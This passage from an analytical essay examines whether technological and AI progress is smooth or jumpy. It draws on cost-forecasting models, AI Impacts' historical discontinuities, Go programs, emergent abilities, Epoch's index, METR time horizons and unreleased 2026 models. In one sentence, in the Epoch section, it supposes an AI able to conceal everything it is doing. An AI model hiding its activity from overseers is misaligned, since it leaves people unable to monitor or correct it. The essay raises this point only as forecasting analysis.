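measured in units of the technology's estimated yearly variance. The τ inside the brackets comes from the surprises that accumulate during the forecast. The τ²/m comes from misjudging μ, a mistake that the forecaster repeats for every year of the forecast. The fraction in front allows for the difficulty of estimating the variance from a few years of data. With five yearly changes to learn from, the formula gives 2.4 for a forecast one year ahead and 60 for one ten years ahead. After taking square roots, the typical error is five times as large.

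Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by placing themselves at each date in the past and using only the data available by then. This gave them 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with time as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as they should have been. To correct this, they let part of each surprise carry over into the following year:

yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = μ + vₜ + θvₜ₋₁.

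A θ of 0.63 fitted the errors best, so a surprise in one year tends to be followed the next year by another in the same direction, about 63 percent as large.

The corrected model also gives a forecast for solar panels, whose price had been falling by about 10 percent a year. Its median forecast is that after ten years the price will be 37 percent of its 2013 level, with about a two in three chance that it will be between 18 and 76 percent. A steady trend can therefore leave a good deal of uncertainty about how far a technology will progress in a decade.

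If costs fell mainly in rare, large jumps, a few of the surprises would be far bigger than a bell curve allows. Farmer and Lafond found little sign of this. They did find that faster-improving technologies were more erratic, with the size of a typical yearly surprise close to

0.02 + 0.76|μ|.

For a technology that gets about 10 percent cheaper each year, a typical surprise is roughly 0.10, or about one year's progress. A jump of ten years' progress would be ten times that size, which is practically impossible if surprises follow a bell curve.

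This result has limitations. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no clear improvement, including nuclear power. More than half of those left were chemicals or metals, and many of the records covered only 10 to 20 years. The data do contain structural breaks, where a trend changes abruptly. Farmer and Lafond concluded that these breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless, which is a weaker claim than saying progress is always smooth.

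### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. A product's cost depends on materials, machinery, wages and the skill of everyone who makes it, so a factory can reduce it a little every year. The best performance on the market changes only when a company releases a better product. Sood and colleagues measure performance, so if a manufacturer spent ten years making the same lamp more cheaply, they would record no progress.

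The studies also differ in what they count as one technology. Sood and colleagues treat liquid-crystal and cathode-ray monitors as separate technologies, while Farmer and Lafond's DNA sequencing data give the cost of reading a human-sized genome by whatever method laboratories were using. Combining several methods can make progress look smoother, because one may improve while another stalls. Liquid-crystal monitors first became sharper than cathode-ray ones in 1996, fell behind for a few years, and moved ahead for good in 2001. A graph of either technology alone would leave out some of the improvements in the sharpest screen available. But a succession of technologies can also produce a jump if a new one enters the market far ahead of the old one.

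A more basic reason is that any record of the best performance so far looks like a staircase. It can't fall, and it rises only when something beats it. Imagine a product whose quality varies at random from year to year without getting better on average. The chance that the tenth year is the best so far is 1 in 10, and for the fiftieth year it is 1 in 50. Over fifty years, the expected number of record-setting years, including the first, is

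1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/50 ≈ 4.5.

A graph of the record would show a few steps with increasingly long waits between them, even though the technology had no breakthroughs or periods of stagnation. Real technologies improve, so they set records more often than this, but their flat stretches have the same cause. Sood and colleagues acknowledge that they assume no minor improvements between steps. We therefore cannot tell from their evidence whether engineers were stuck during the flat years or making progress that had not yet reached a product.

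Farmer and Lafond's data have the opposite bias. Many of their figures are yearly averages, so half of a sudden price drop in July appears in that year's figure and half in the next. Averaging also makes one year's surprise resemble the next year's, which may explain part of the carry-over they found.

Neither study establishes how often a technology jumps far above its trend. Progress in regular steps stays close to a smooth curve, so the important question for takeoff is whether some steps are much larger than expected from the trend.

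### The search for large jumps

AI Impacts looked for such steps directly. Its researchers collected suggestions of inventions that might have caused sudden progress, found historical data on them, and examined 38 trends in about 21 areas. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last updated substantially in 2020, measures a jump in years of earlier progress, as in Grace's definition of a discontinuity, and subtracts the time that has passed since the previous value:

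size of jump = (new value − previous value) / past yearly progress − years since the previous value.

In the group's example, a measure had been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600. Five years later, a new development took it to 800. That 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate but took 5, so the jump is 95 years. For trends that grow by a constant percentage, the group did the same calculation with logarithms.

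Subtracting the waiting time solves much of the staircase problem. If a lamp improves by 12 percent every 20 years, each improvement represents 20 years of progress after a 20-year wait, so it counts as a jump of zero years.

AI Impacts called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new value fell well outside any plausible continuation of it. Ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust. The reasons in the last column draw on *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), and several are tentative.

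| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 | Start of a burst of pyramid building |
| *Great Eastern* steamship, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 | One engineer's ambition |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Messages no longer went by ship |
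| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | A working cable after the first had failed |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 | Unusual military demand |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | 351 | Aircraft reached the necessary range |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest span | Over 100 | New design theory and a valuable site |
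| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 | New source of energy |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | About 500 | Rockets reached the necessary range |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 | New class of material |

The transatlantic flight is a jump only because the trend measures the speed of craft that can cross the Atlantic. The Wright Flyer could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. If it had had the range to cross in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Instead, aircraft became faster for 16 years before they could fly the necessary 1,600 miles or so, and all of that improvement entered the record at once.

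Missiles are a purer example of this. Once its engine cuts out, a ballistic missile flies like a thrown ball, so it must first reach a very high speed to cross an ocean. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, Grace estimates that the shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots. Before such missiles, the fastest aircraft to have carried a military load across managed 288 knots. Even if rockets improved only a little every year, the record speed for crossing the ocean would still jump when one first succeeded, though anyone tracking rocket speeds could have predicted the jump.

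Nuclear weapons and the superconductor followed discoveries in basic physics. After the superconductor, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducted rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41 degrees a year before it. Grace noticed sharp changes in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of them at least one change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a jump is a warning that further rapid progress may follow.

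Other jumps happened because someone wanted an extreme result that hardly anyone else had found worthwhile. Two such jumps had little effect on the world. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years. The Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles into the air, but they carried little explosive and were too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city.

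This pattern favours Christiano's view. Grace separated measures close to the purpose of an activity from features, her term for qualities that are desirable but not the main point, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends in features averaged 4.6 jumps of ten or more years of progress, and the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. None of the six trends closest to a product's purpose had a large jump. Even nuclear weapons, which brought 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate in explosive power by weight, brought no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, although the evidence on cost is weak. However, Grace did not measure how hard people were trying to improve each quantity, and she lists the effect of effort as an open question.

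Famous inventions did not reliably produce jumps in progress. Penicillin caused no jump in progress at reducing American deaths from syphilis, partly because doctors already had an effective, though much more unpleasant, treatment. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 may have been 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend, but the records of earlier gins are too unreliable to be sure.

### Why the search gives no base rate

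Of the 38 trends, 12 (32 percent) had at least one large, robust jump. AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain one, so this share is not the chance that a new technology will have such a jump. AI Impacts describes its figures as a loose upper bound on how common these jumps are in similar trends. Four of the ten events came from three trends, all about the speed of crossing the Atlantic. If the researchers had also measured Pacific crossings, they might have counted some of the same advances again. The study therefore doesn't provide the base rate that Shah's method requires.

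Large, robust jumps accounted for about 14 percent of progress in the trends AI Impacts studied, or 16 percent on a logarithmic scale. Because AI Impacts was looking for jumps, the share in ordinary trends is probably lower. Christiano had guessed that about 10 percent of progress in algorithms comes from big jumps, which seems reasonable for technology in general. But this evidence doesn't show that his guess is right for algorithms, which made up very little of the sample.

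The search also helps reconcile Farmer and Lafond's result with the existence of enormous jumps. AI Impacts found, on average, one large, robust jump for every 1,000 years of data on a trend, and Farmer and Lafond's 53 records add up to about 1,000 years. Even if large jumps were as common in costs as in the trends AI Impacts selected, we would expect only about one in these records. Farmer and Lafond have good evidence that costs usually fall steadily, but too little data to rule out rare exceptions.

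The size of a jump also depends on the trend it is compared with. Before the *Great Eastern*, British warships were growing in size at an increasing rate, along a curve that pointed to ships of unlimited size by the late 1860s. Compared with that curve, the ship was only 11 or 13 years early instead of 400. Measuring jumps in years also makes gains in slow-moving fields look larger. Sood and colleagues estimate that incandescent bulbs improved by about 2 percent a year, so doubling their efficiency would count as 35 years of progress, while a doubling in magnetic storage would count as little more than two years.

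### An example from matrix multiplication

Both problems arise in a recent case from mathematics. A matrix is a table of numbers, and the standard method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ multiplications. Mathematicians compare faster methods by their exponent, the power of n that describes how the number of steps grows for very large matrices. Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) explains that the exponent can't be lower than 2, because just writing down the answer takes about n² steps.

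In 1969, Volker Strassen found a matrix multiplication method with an exponent of about 2.81. Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd had reduced the exponent to about 2.376 by 1990, and then progress almost stopped. Alman and Vassilevska Williams, for example, lowered the best known exponent from 2.37287 to 2.37286. By 2024 it was about 2.371.

The matrix multiplication exponent then fell to 2.25 within a few days. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI released an AI-generated result below 2.258 in late September 2026 and another at exactly 2.25 on 2 October. Several mathematicians soon found their own proofs of the second result, and *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives a method that achieves it.

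The total fall was about 0.121. How many years of earlier progress this represents depends on where one starts counting:

| Starting point | Exponent at the time | Average fall per year until 2024 | Years of progress in the 2026 fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.807 | 0.0079 | About 15 |
| Coppersmith and Winograd, 1990 | 2.3755 | 0.00012 | About 1,000 |

AI Impacts would subtract the two years since the previous record, which makes little difference. The jump is moderate by the first calculation and large by the second. There is a case for each starting point. A forecaster in 2024 would probably have extended the pace since 1990, because it had lasted more than thirty years. But that pace mostly reflects attempts to refine a single family of methods, and mathematicians proved in 2015 that broad extensions of that family could not get below about 2.31. The longer period includes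 the 1970s and 1980s, when new ideas arrived more often, so it may be a better guide to what a new idea can do.

The size of the fall also depends on the scale used to measure it. Many researchers expected the true exponent to be 2. If we measure the remaining distance to 2 and assume that it shrinks by the same percentage each year, the fall equals about 28 years of progress at the pace since 1969. In November 2026, OpenAI released a proof, formalised in the proof-checking program Lean, that no method can achieve an exponent below 2.25. By that result, the fall covered all the remaining distance, so there can be no later progress to compare with the earlier trend.

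By any of these calculations, the exponent fell faster than its trend. But Maier notes that the exponent describes how the number of operations grows for very large matrices, and that the discovery would not change practical computing.

The exponent measures what mathematicians, now working with AI, have been able to prove, not how capable the AI is. An AI system could get better at mathematics by the same amount every month, fail at this problem for years, and then solve it once it was good enough. The exponent would drop all at once even though the system had improved smoothly. To find out whether AI capability itself had jumped, researchers would need to compare successive systems on problems of widely varying difficulty.

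## Whether AI itself has advanced smoothly so far

Ratings for the board game Go put programs of very different strength on one scale, so their progress can be compared over time. Between 2015 and 2017, DeepMind's Go programs moved about ten years ahead of the earlier trend. On broader measures, which combine many tasks, progress has sped up at least once since 2023, and probably twice, but by the best estimates no released model has been more than about seven months ahead of the trend.

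### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. AlphaGo Zero, which followed in October 2017, learned entirely by playing itself, yet it was much stronger than AlphaGo. Yudkowsky saw this progress as a break in the trend. Hanson saw it as one large advance from an unchanged distribution of advances, and Christiano attributed it to how little anyone had invested in Go before.

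The size of the break depends on the ratings used. In the Elo system, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about 76 percent of the time. In his exchange with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, and that AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At 200 points a year, that is 16 years of progress in 5 years, which put AlphaGo Zero 11 years ahead of the trend. The table shows the same calculation for the ratings DeepMind published.

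| Program | Year | Rating | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, version that beat the European champion Fan Hui | 2015 | 3,144 | About 3 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee Sedol | 2016 | 3,739 | About 5 |
| AlphaGo Master | 2017 | 4,858 | About 9 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | 5,185 | About 11 |

The first version was only slightly early, and most of the lead came from two years of refinement. Christiano had first estimated the final lead at five or six years, measuring skill in handicap stones instead of Elo points. Yudkowsky suspected that Christiano had chosen this measure with hindsight. Christiano replied that his graph of earlier progress dated from 2014, but raised his estimate to about ten years. He made some allowance for the extra hardware the programs used during play and for self-play's tendency to exaggerate rating differences.

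Chess could help test Christiano's explanation, since programmers had worked much harder on chess than on Go. If low investment caused the jump in Go, the same methods should have produced a smaller jump in chess. Christiano asked Yudkowsky what he expected the chess graph to look like. Yudkowsky guessed that it would bend upward somewhat for DeepMind's programs, but he had no strong opinion and did not remember anyone being surprised. Christiano did not know how large the effect was either, so the explanation remained untested.

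Christiano accepted that takeoff would be extremely fast if AI's ability to improve AI advanced as Go programs had. He doubted that this ability would advance that way, because he expected far more people to be working on it than had worked on Go programs.

### Emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called a language model's ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, but scores rose sharply once models reached that size.

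Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring. More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities they examined in one large collection of tasks appeared under just two scoring rules, one of which gives no credit unless the whole answer is exactly right. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic answers, GPT-3's improvement looked smooth. They also made image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by using all-or-nothing scoring.

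Suppose a task has 50 steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the result. The chance of success is then p⁵⁰. The last column of the table gives the length of task the model would complete half the time.

| Accuracy per step | Success on the 50-step task | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 7 steps |
| 0.99 | 61% | 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 95% | 693 steps |

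Each row has a tenth of the errors of the row above, which is steady progress on a logarithmic scale. Yet from one row to the next, the model goes from almost never completing the task to completing it more than half the time. This jump is misleading as a measure of how the model is improving, but it matters to anyone who needs all 50 steps done. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore weakened the case for a capability jump without ruling out sudden effects.

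Later work has found that scoring does not fully explain sudden improvements. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), trained models of several sizes and compared them by loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On some tests, including school mathematics problems, models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain level, and then they improved. The threshold remained with scores that give partial credit. In another 2024 paper, Schaeffer and a different group of colleagues showed that multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because they depend on how likely the model finds each wrong answer as well as the right one, and these probabilities need not change together.

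These studies plot ability against a model's size or its loss, whereas takeoff concerns calendar time. If an ability appears only when developers multiply computing power by ten, how soon it arrives depends on how long that increase takes. Average ability could also rise smoothly even if many individual abilities emerge abruptly, because they could emerge at different times.

### Epoch's capabilities index

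The research group Epoch AI publishes such an average, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single benchmark stops being informative once models can answer nearly all of its questions, so Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale that covers a longer period. The method comes from educational testing. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shape. Because some models have taken both old and new benchmarks, Epoch can estimate all these quantities together. It fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

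| Model | Released | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.3 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.4 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 146.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 |

These scores come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which finds that the best score began rising about 90 percent faster in April 2024. By late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra topped the index.

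The change in slope is much clearer than any jump. The largest single gain after GPT-4 came from o1, an early "reasoning" model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. It beat the previous record, set three months earlier, by 5.9 points. The record had been rising by about 7 points a year since GPT-4, so o1 was nearly seven months early by AI Impacts' formula. None of the models that set records in 2025 was more than about two months ahead of the faster pace that began in 2024. Even these small leads are uncertain, because Epoch's margin of error for a single model is often several points.

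Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests the change in slope more carefully. For each of four measures of capability, it compares eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fits each curve to the early data, checks how well the curve predicts the next six months, and repeats this as more data is added. On three of the four measures, the best predictions came from using one straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest. The reasoning models started higher, and their line was two to three times as steep.

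This result includes both a jump in level and a change in slope. However, several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the data do not show whether the rate of progress changed abruptly in 2024 or rose gradually. The difference matters under definitions like the one in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, which also counts a sudden change in the rate as a discontinuity.

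Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, which gives models five attempts to write working code without outside tools. The other three draw heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can use reinforcement learning to reward models automatically for correct ones. Epoch AI warns that other abilities may not have sped up as much. An average can also rise smoothly even when one ability jumps. If, as Yudkowsky suggests, the danger begins when an AI can conceal everything it is doing, a smooth index of test scores would give little warning.

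### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can do. It records how long skilled people take over each task, then estimates the length at which the model succeeds half the time. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

1 / (1 + (t/H)ᵝ),

where H is the model's time horizon and β is how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The measure avoids much of the problem with all-or-nothing scoring. In the 50-step example, the length completed half the time grows tenfold in each row, even as the success rate leaps and then levels off.

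Horizons have grown exponentially, and their doubling time has shortened. The first three rows below come from Greenblatt (2025), *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, and the last from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Historical average | 210 days | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
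| 2025, to August | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| METR's update of November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

METR changed its tasks over this period, so the rows are not strictly comparable. In January 2026, for instance, new tasks and software reduced its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, according to *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*. But the overall change is large. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of that update, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computing power, but it had not slowed by November 2026. The best models by then, including GPT-6 Astra, could do tasks that take a person about a working week.

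Greenblatt had thought that much larger training runs might produce a very large jump in 2025, and found that they did not. Claude Opus 4.6 looked more like a jump in early 2026. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that its time horizon was about 12 hours, compared with about 5 for the best model ten weeks earlier. At a doubling time of 131 days, that put it roughly two and a half months ahead of trend. But the 95 percent confidence interval was 5.3 to 66 hours, so the model could have been slightly behind the trend or more than a year ahead of it. The interval was that wide because METR had few tasks left that the newest models could not do, a problem it acknowledged in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

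Statisticians and other analysts have examined how much of the trend in AI time horizons comes from the method used to estimate them. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. For AI, tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard as tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A small improvement could take a model through the easier range and look like a jump. But the best models passed that range around the end of 2024, so this effect can't explain why horizons have grown faster since then.

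ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, tested in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* whether uncertainty about how long the tasks take people could have produced the trend. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and a plausible systematic error could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. An error that affects all tasks equally would not change the slope of the trend, but one that grows with task length would. This could happen if METR had hired more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more of METR's data.

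A more serious criticism is that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons predicted from Epoch's index with figures OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the predicted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap may come from converting index scores into horizons. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied, which casts doubt on the predicted growth rate as well as the predicted horizons.

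Work that requires judgment lags too. METR's November update added more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to use, but the researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of employees, Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* A smooth trend on tasks that a computer can check is therefore weaker evidence about judgment, which could improve more slowly or more abruptly.

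### A jump at Mythos, or a steeper slope?

The best candidate for a jump in 2026 is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the company's best models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, which put it about five months ahead. Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's because few results link the two versions, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method.

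A jump in level and a change of slope have different consequences. If a model appears at time t₀, we can write the index after that date as

y(t) = y₀ + bt + J + c(t − t₀),

where y₀ + bt is the old trend, J is the jump and c is the increase in slope. With Anthropic's figures, a jump alone would leave later models 5.8 points above the old line indefinitely. If the slope doubled instead, models would be 5.8 points above the line after five months, 13.6 after a year and 27.2 after two. In the first few months, a handful of models with wide margins of error can't distinguish the two cases.

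Mythos Preview may have been a one-off jump, or a smaller advance than it seemed. *Over eight months of progress in two* suggests that Anthropic simply trained a larger class of model, in which case progress might slow down again. It adds that Anthropic may have tuned its models to its internal benchmarks. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates put Mythos on the existing trend in Epoch's public index. Anthropic's next model, Opus 4.7, was only about one point above the old trend line.

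Later evidence also points to a steeper slope. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data, including scores for unreleased models, for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump at Mythos could explain the public models alone, but that the internal models rule this out.

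In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits well. The analyst also warns that the points might line up by chance, and that an index of this kind may tend to produce straight lines because people design new benchmarks in response to the latest models. The data support some acceleration more strongly than any exact figure for it.

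### Unreleased models

Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching its conclusion. Outside readers can check the index scores, but not most of the evidence that METR considered stronger.

The public record may also be well behind the frontier. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than any they have released. In the one result that is public, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an event on which Christiano and Yudkowsky had both given odds. The proof came before any AI-driven growth of 7 percent a year, so it slightly favours Yudkowsky's forecast. The public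 can't tell whether the model was a jump, because it has no series of scores leading up to it.

It is unclear how far the strongest internal models are ahead of public ones. In METR's graph, dprkay noticed two internal models that share dates with public ones and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, about three weeks of progress at the recent pace. But these may be different versions of the same underlying models, in which case we could learn little from them about the gap.

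A changing delay between building a model and releasing it would distort the public trend in capability, whereas a constant delay would only shift it a few months later. Suppose capability inside a company rises steadily, and the company releases one model eight months after building it and the next after only two. The second will look six months ahead of trend. If the delay grows instead, public progress will seem to slow. Some people at Anthropic and OpenAI are now debating whether to keep their best models for internal use only. If both companies did so, public progress could appear to stall while their internal models kept improving.

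## How steady improvement can have sudden effects

AI could have sudden effects even if its capability rose smoothly. In August 2026, specialists in historical codes still described their work as passing guesses back and forth with a computer. By mid-October, people using general-purpose AI models had solved most of a well-known list of unsolved ciphers. Disruption theory could explain this change without a jump in capability. A steadily improving product becomes useful to a customer once it meets that customer's needs. If many customers have similar needs, it becomes useful to all of them at about the same time.

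This part of the theory has held up better than the rest because it doesn't depend on the claims that failed. It applies whether an entrant or an incumbent makes the product. It also doesn't require established products to have overshot customers' needs, which King and Baatartogtokh's experts found in only 22 percent of cases. But forecasters can't use it to determine whether a given technology will ever reach the threshold.

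### Adner's model of demand

Christensen explained disruption mainly through the decisions of firms. In *When Are Technologies Disruptive?* (2002), the business strategy researcher Ron Adner looked more closely at customers and asked what they must be like for a worse product to displace a better one.

In Adner's model, each customer has a minimum level of performance, below which a product is useless to them at any price. Above that minimum, extra performance adds value, but each improvement adds less than the one before. A formula simpler than Adner's has both properties. Let D be a customer's minimum, and let a product with performance P be worth

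V × (1 − D/P)

to that customer. The product is worth nothing when P equals D, and its value approaches V as P grows. Suppose V is $1,000, D is 1, and a rival product costs $100 less but always has half the performance.

| | Better product | Cheaper product | Difference in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | Performance 4, worth $750 | Performance 2, worth $500 | $250 |
| After both improve fourfold | Performance 16, worth $938 | Performance 8, worth $875 | $63 |

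At first the customer pays the extra $100 for the better product. Later the better product is worth only $63 more to the customer, who then buys the cheaper one. The customer switches when the better product reaches ten times the customer's minimum. The cheaper product never gains on the better one in relative terms, and neither product improves suddenly.

Adner therefore emphasises the total price of a product over its price per unit of performance. In 1981, the 5.25-inch disk drive cost four times as much per megabyte as the 8-inch drive, but $1,000 less in total. Once the smaller drive held enough data for a particular user, the cost per megabyte mattered less to them.

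Disruption also depends on how the needs of different customer groups are related. If neither group values the improvements made for the other, each technology stays in its own market. If both value them about equally, the two technologies compete in both markets. Disruption occurs when the relationship is lopsided, as it was for disk drives. Makers of small drives increased capacity for desktop users, and minicomputer users wanted more capacity too. But adding capacity to 8-inch drives did not make them small enough to fit on a desk.

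Adner explored these outcomes with computer simulations, which can show that disruption is possible under certain conditions but not how often those conditions hold. Adner and Zemsky later developed a mathematical model in *Disruptive Technologies and the Emergence of Competition* (2005). In that model, the threat of disruption also depends on how fast each technology advances, how many firms use it, the relative sizes of the markets, and whether firms can charge different customers different prices. Pricing can make the effect more abrupt. A firm that has to charge everyone the same price may keep selling to a small group of enthusiasts at a high price, even after its product is good enough for mainstream customers. When selling to the mainstream becomes more profitable, the firm cuts its price and sales jump.

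### How alike users' needs are

A single customer switches all at once, but a whole market switches quickly only if its customers reach their thresholds at similar times. Let P be a technology's performance, and suppose the logarithms of users' requirements follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s. The share of users that the technology can serve is then

Φ((ln P − m)/s),

where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. The share is 10 percent when the expression in brackets is −1.28 and 90 percent when it is 1.28. If performance outgrows requirements at a logarithmic rate of g a year, the share therefore goes from 10 to 90 percent in about

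2.56 × s/g years.

Suppose performance grows by 30 percent a year and requirements by 5 percent. Then g is ln 1.30 − ln 1.05, or about 0.21. The next table compares three markets that differ only in the spread of users' needs. Its second column compares a user more demanding than 90 percent of the market with one more demanding than 10 percent.

| Spread of needs, s | Ratio of high to low requirements | Years from 10 to 90 percent served | Fastest rise in share, in points per year |
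|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 43 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 6 | 17 |
| 1 | 13 | 12 | 9 |

The technology improves at the same steady pace in every row. The amount of warning also differs. Three years before the technology can serve half of all users, it can serve about 26 percent of them if s is 1, but less than 0.1 percent if s is 0.2. When s is 0.2, the number of users would barely change until shortly before the shift, but an observer could see it coming by comparing the technology's performance with users' requirements.

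AI is improving much faster than 30 percent a year on some measures. METR's time horizons, for instance, have recently grown about tenfold a year, which makes g about 2.3. For a hypothetical kind of work in which a short task takes a person 15 minutes and a long one takes 42 hours, s is about 2. If horizons keep growing at that rate, AI would go from handling 10 percent of these tasks to 90 percent in about 2.2 years. At METR's historical average of 3.3-fold a year, it would take 4.3 years.

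If AI's horizon on real work is always shorter than the measured horizon by the same factor, the change comes later but takes just as long. A factor of 33, the smaller of the gaps Naam found, would delay the change by about a year and a half if horizons grow tenfold a year. If horizons on real work also grow more slowly than measured ones, the change takes longer.

The bell curve is a convenient assumption. Requirements may instead cluster around a legal standard, or around the ability of the people who now do a job. AI could then become good enough for most of the work in one occupation within a year or two while remaining inadequate for others. The economy would change more gradually than any single occupation, because occupations would reach their thresholds at different times.

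The time a market takes to change also gives only the ratio s/g. A rapid change could mean that the technology improved quickly or that users had similar needs. Telling these apart requires a separate measure of performance.

### Mathematics in 2026

In March 2026, a doctoral student advised other young mathematicians not to worry too much about AI, but warned that this advice might already be outdated for later readers (*Early-stage mathematicians in the age of AI*, 2026). In November, the mathematician Bryna Kra told a panel at MIT that mathematics had changed more in two months than in the previous hundred years, according to Chu's *Following the “mathocalypse,” mathematicians consider the future* (2026).

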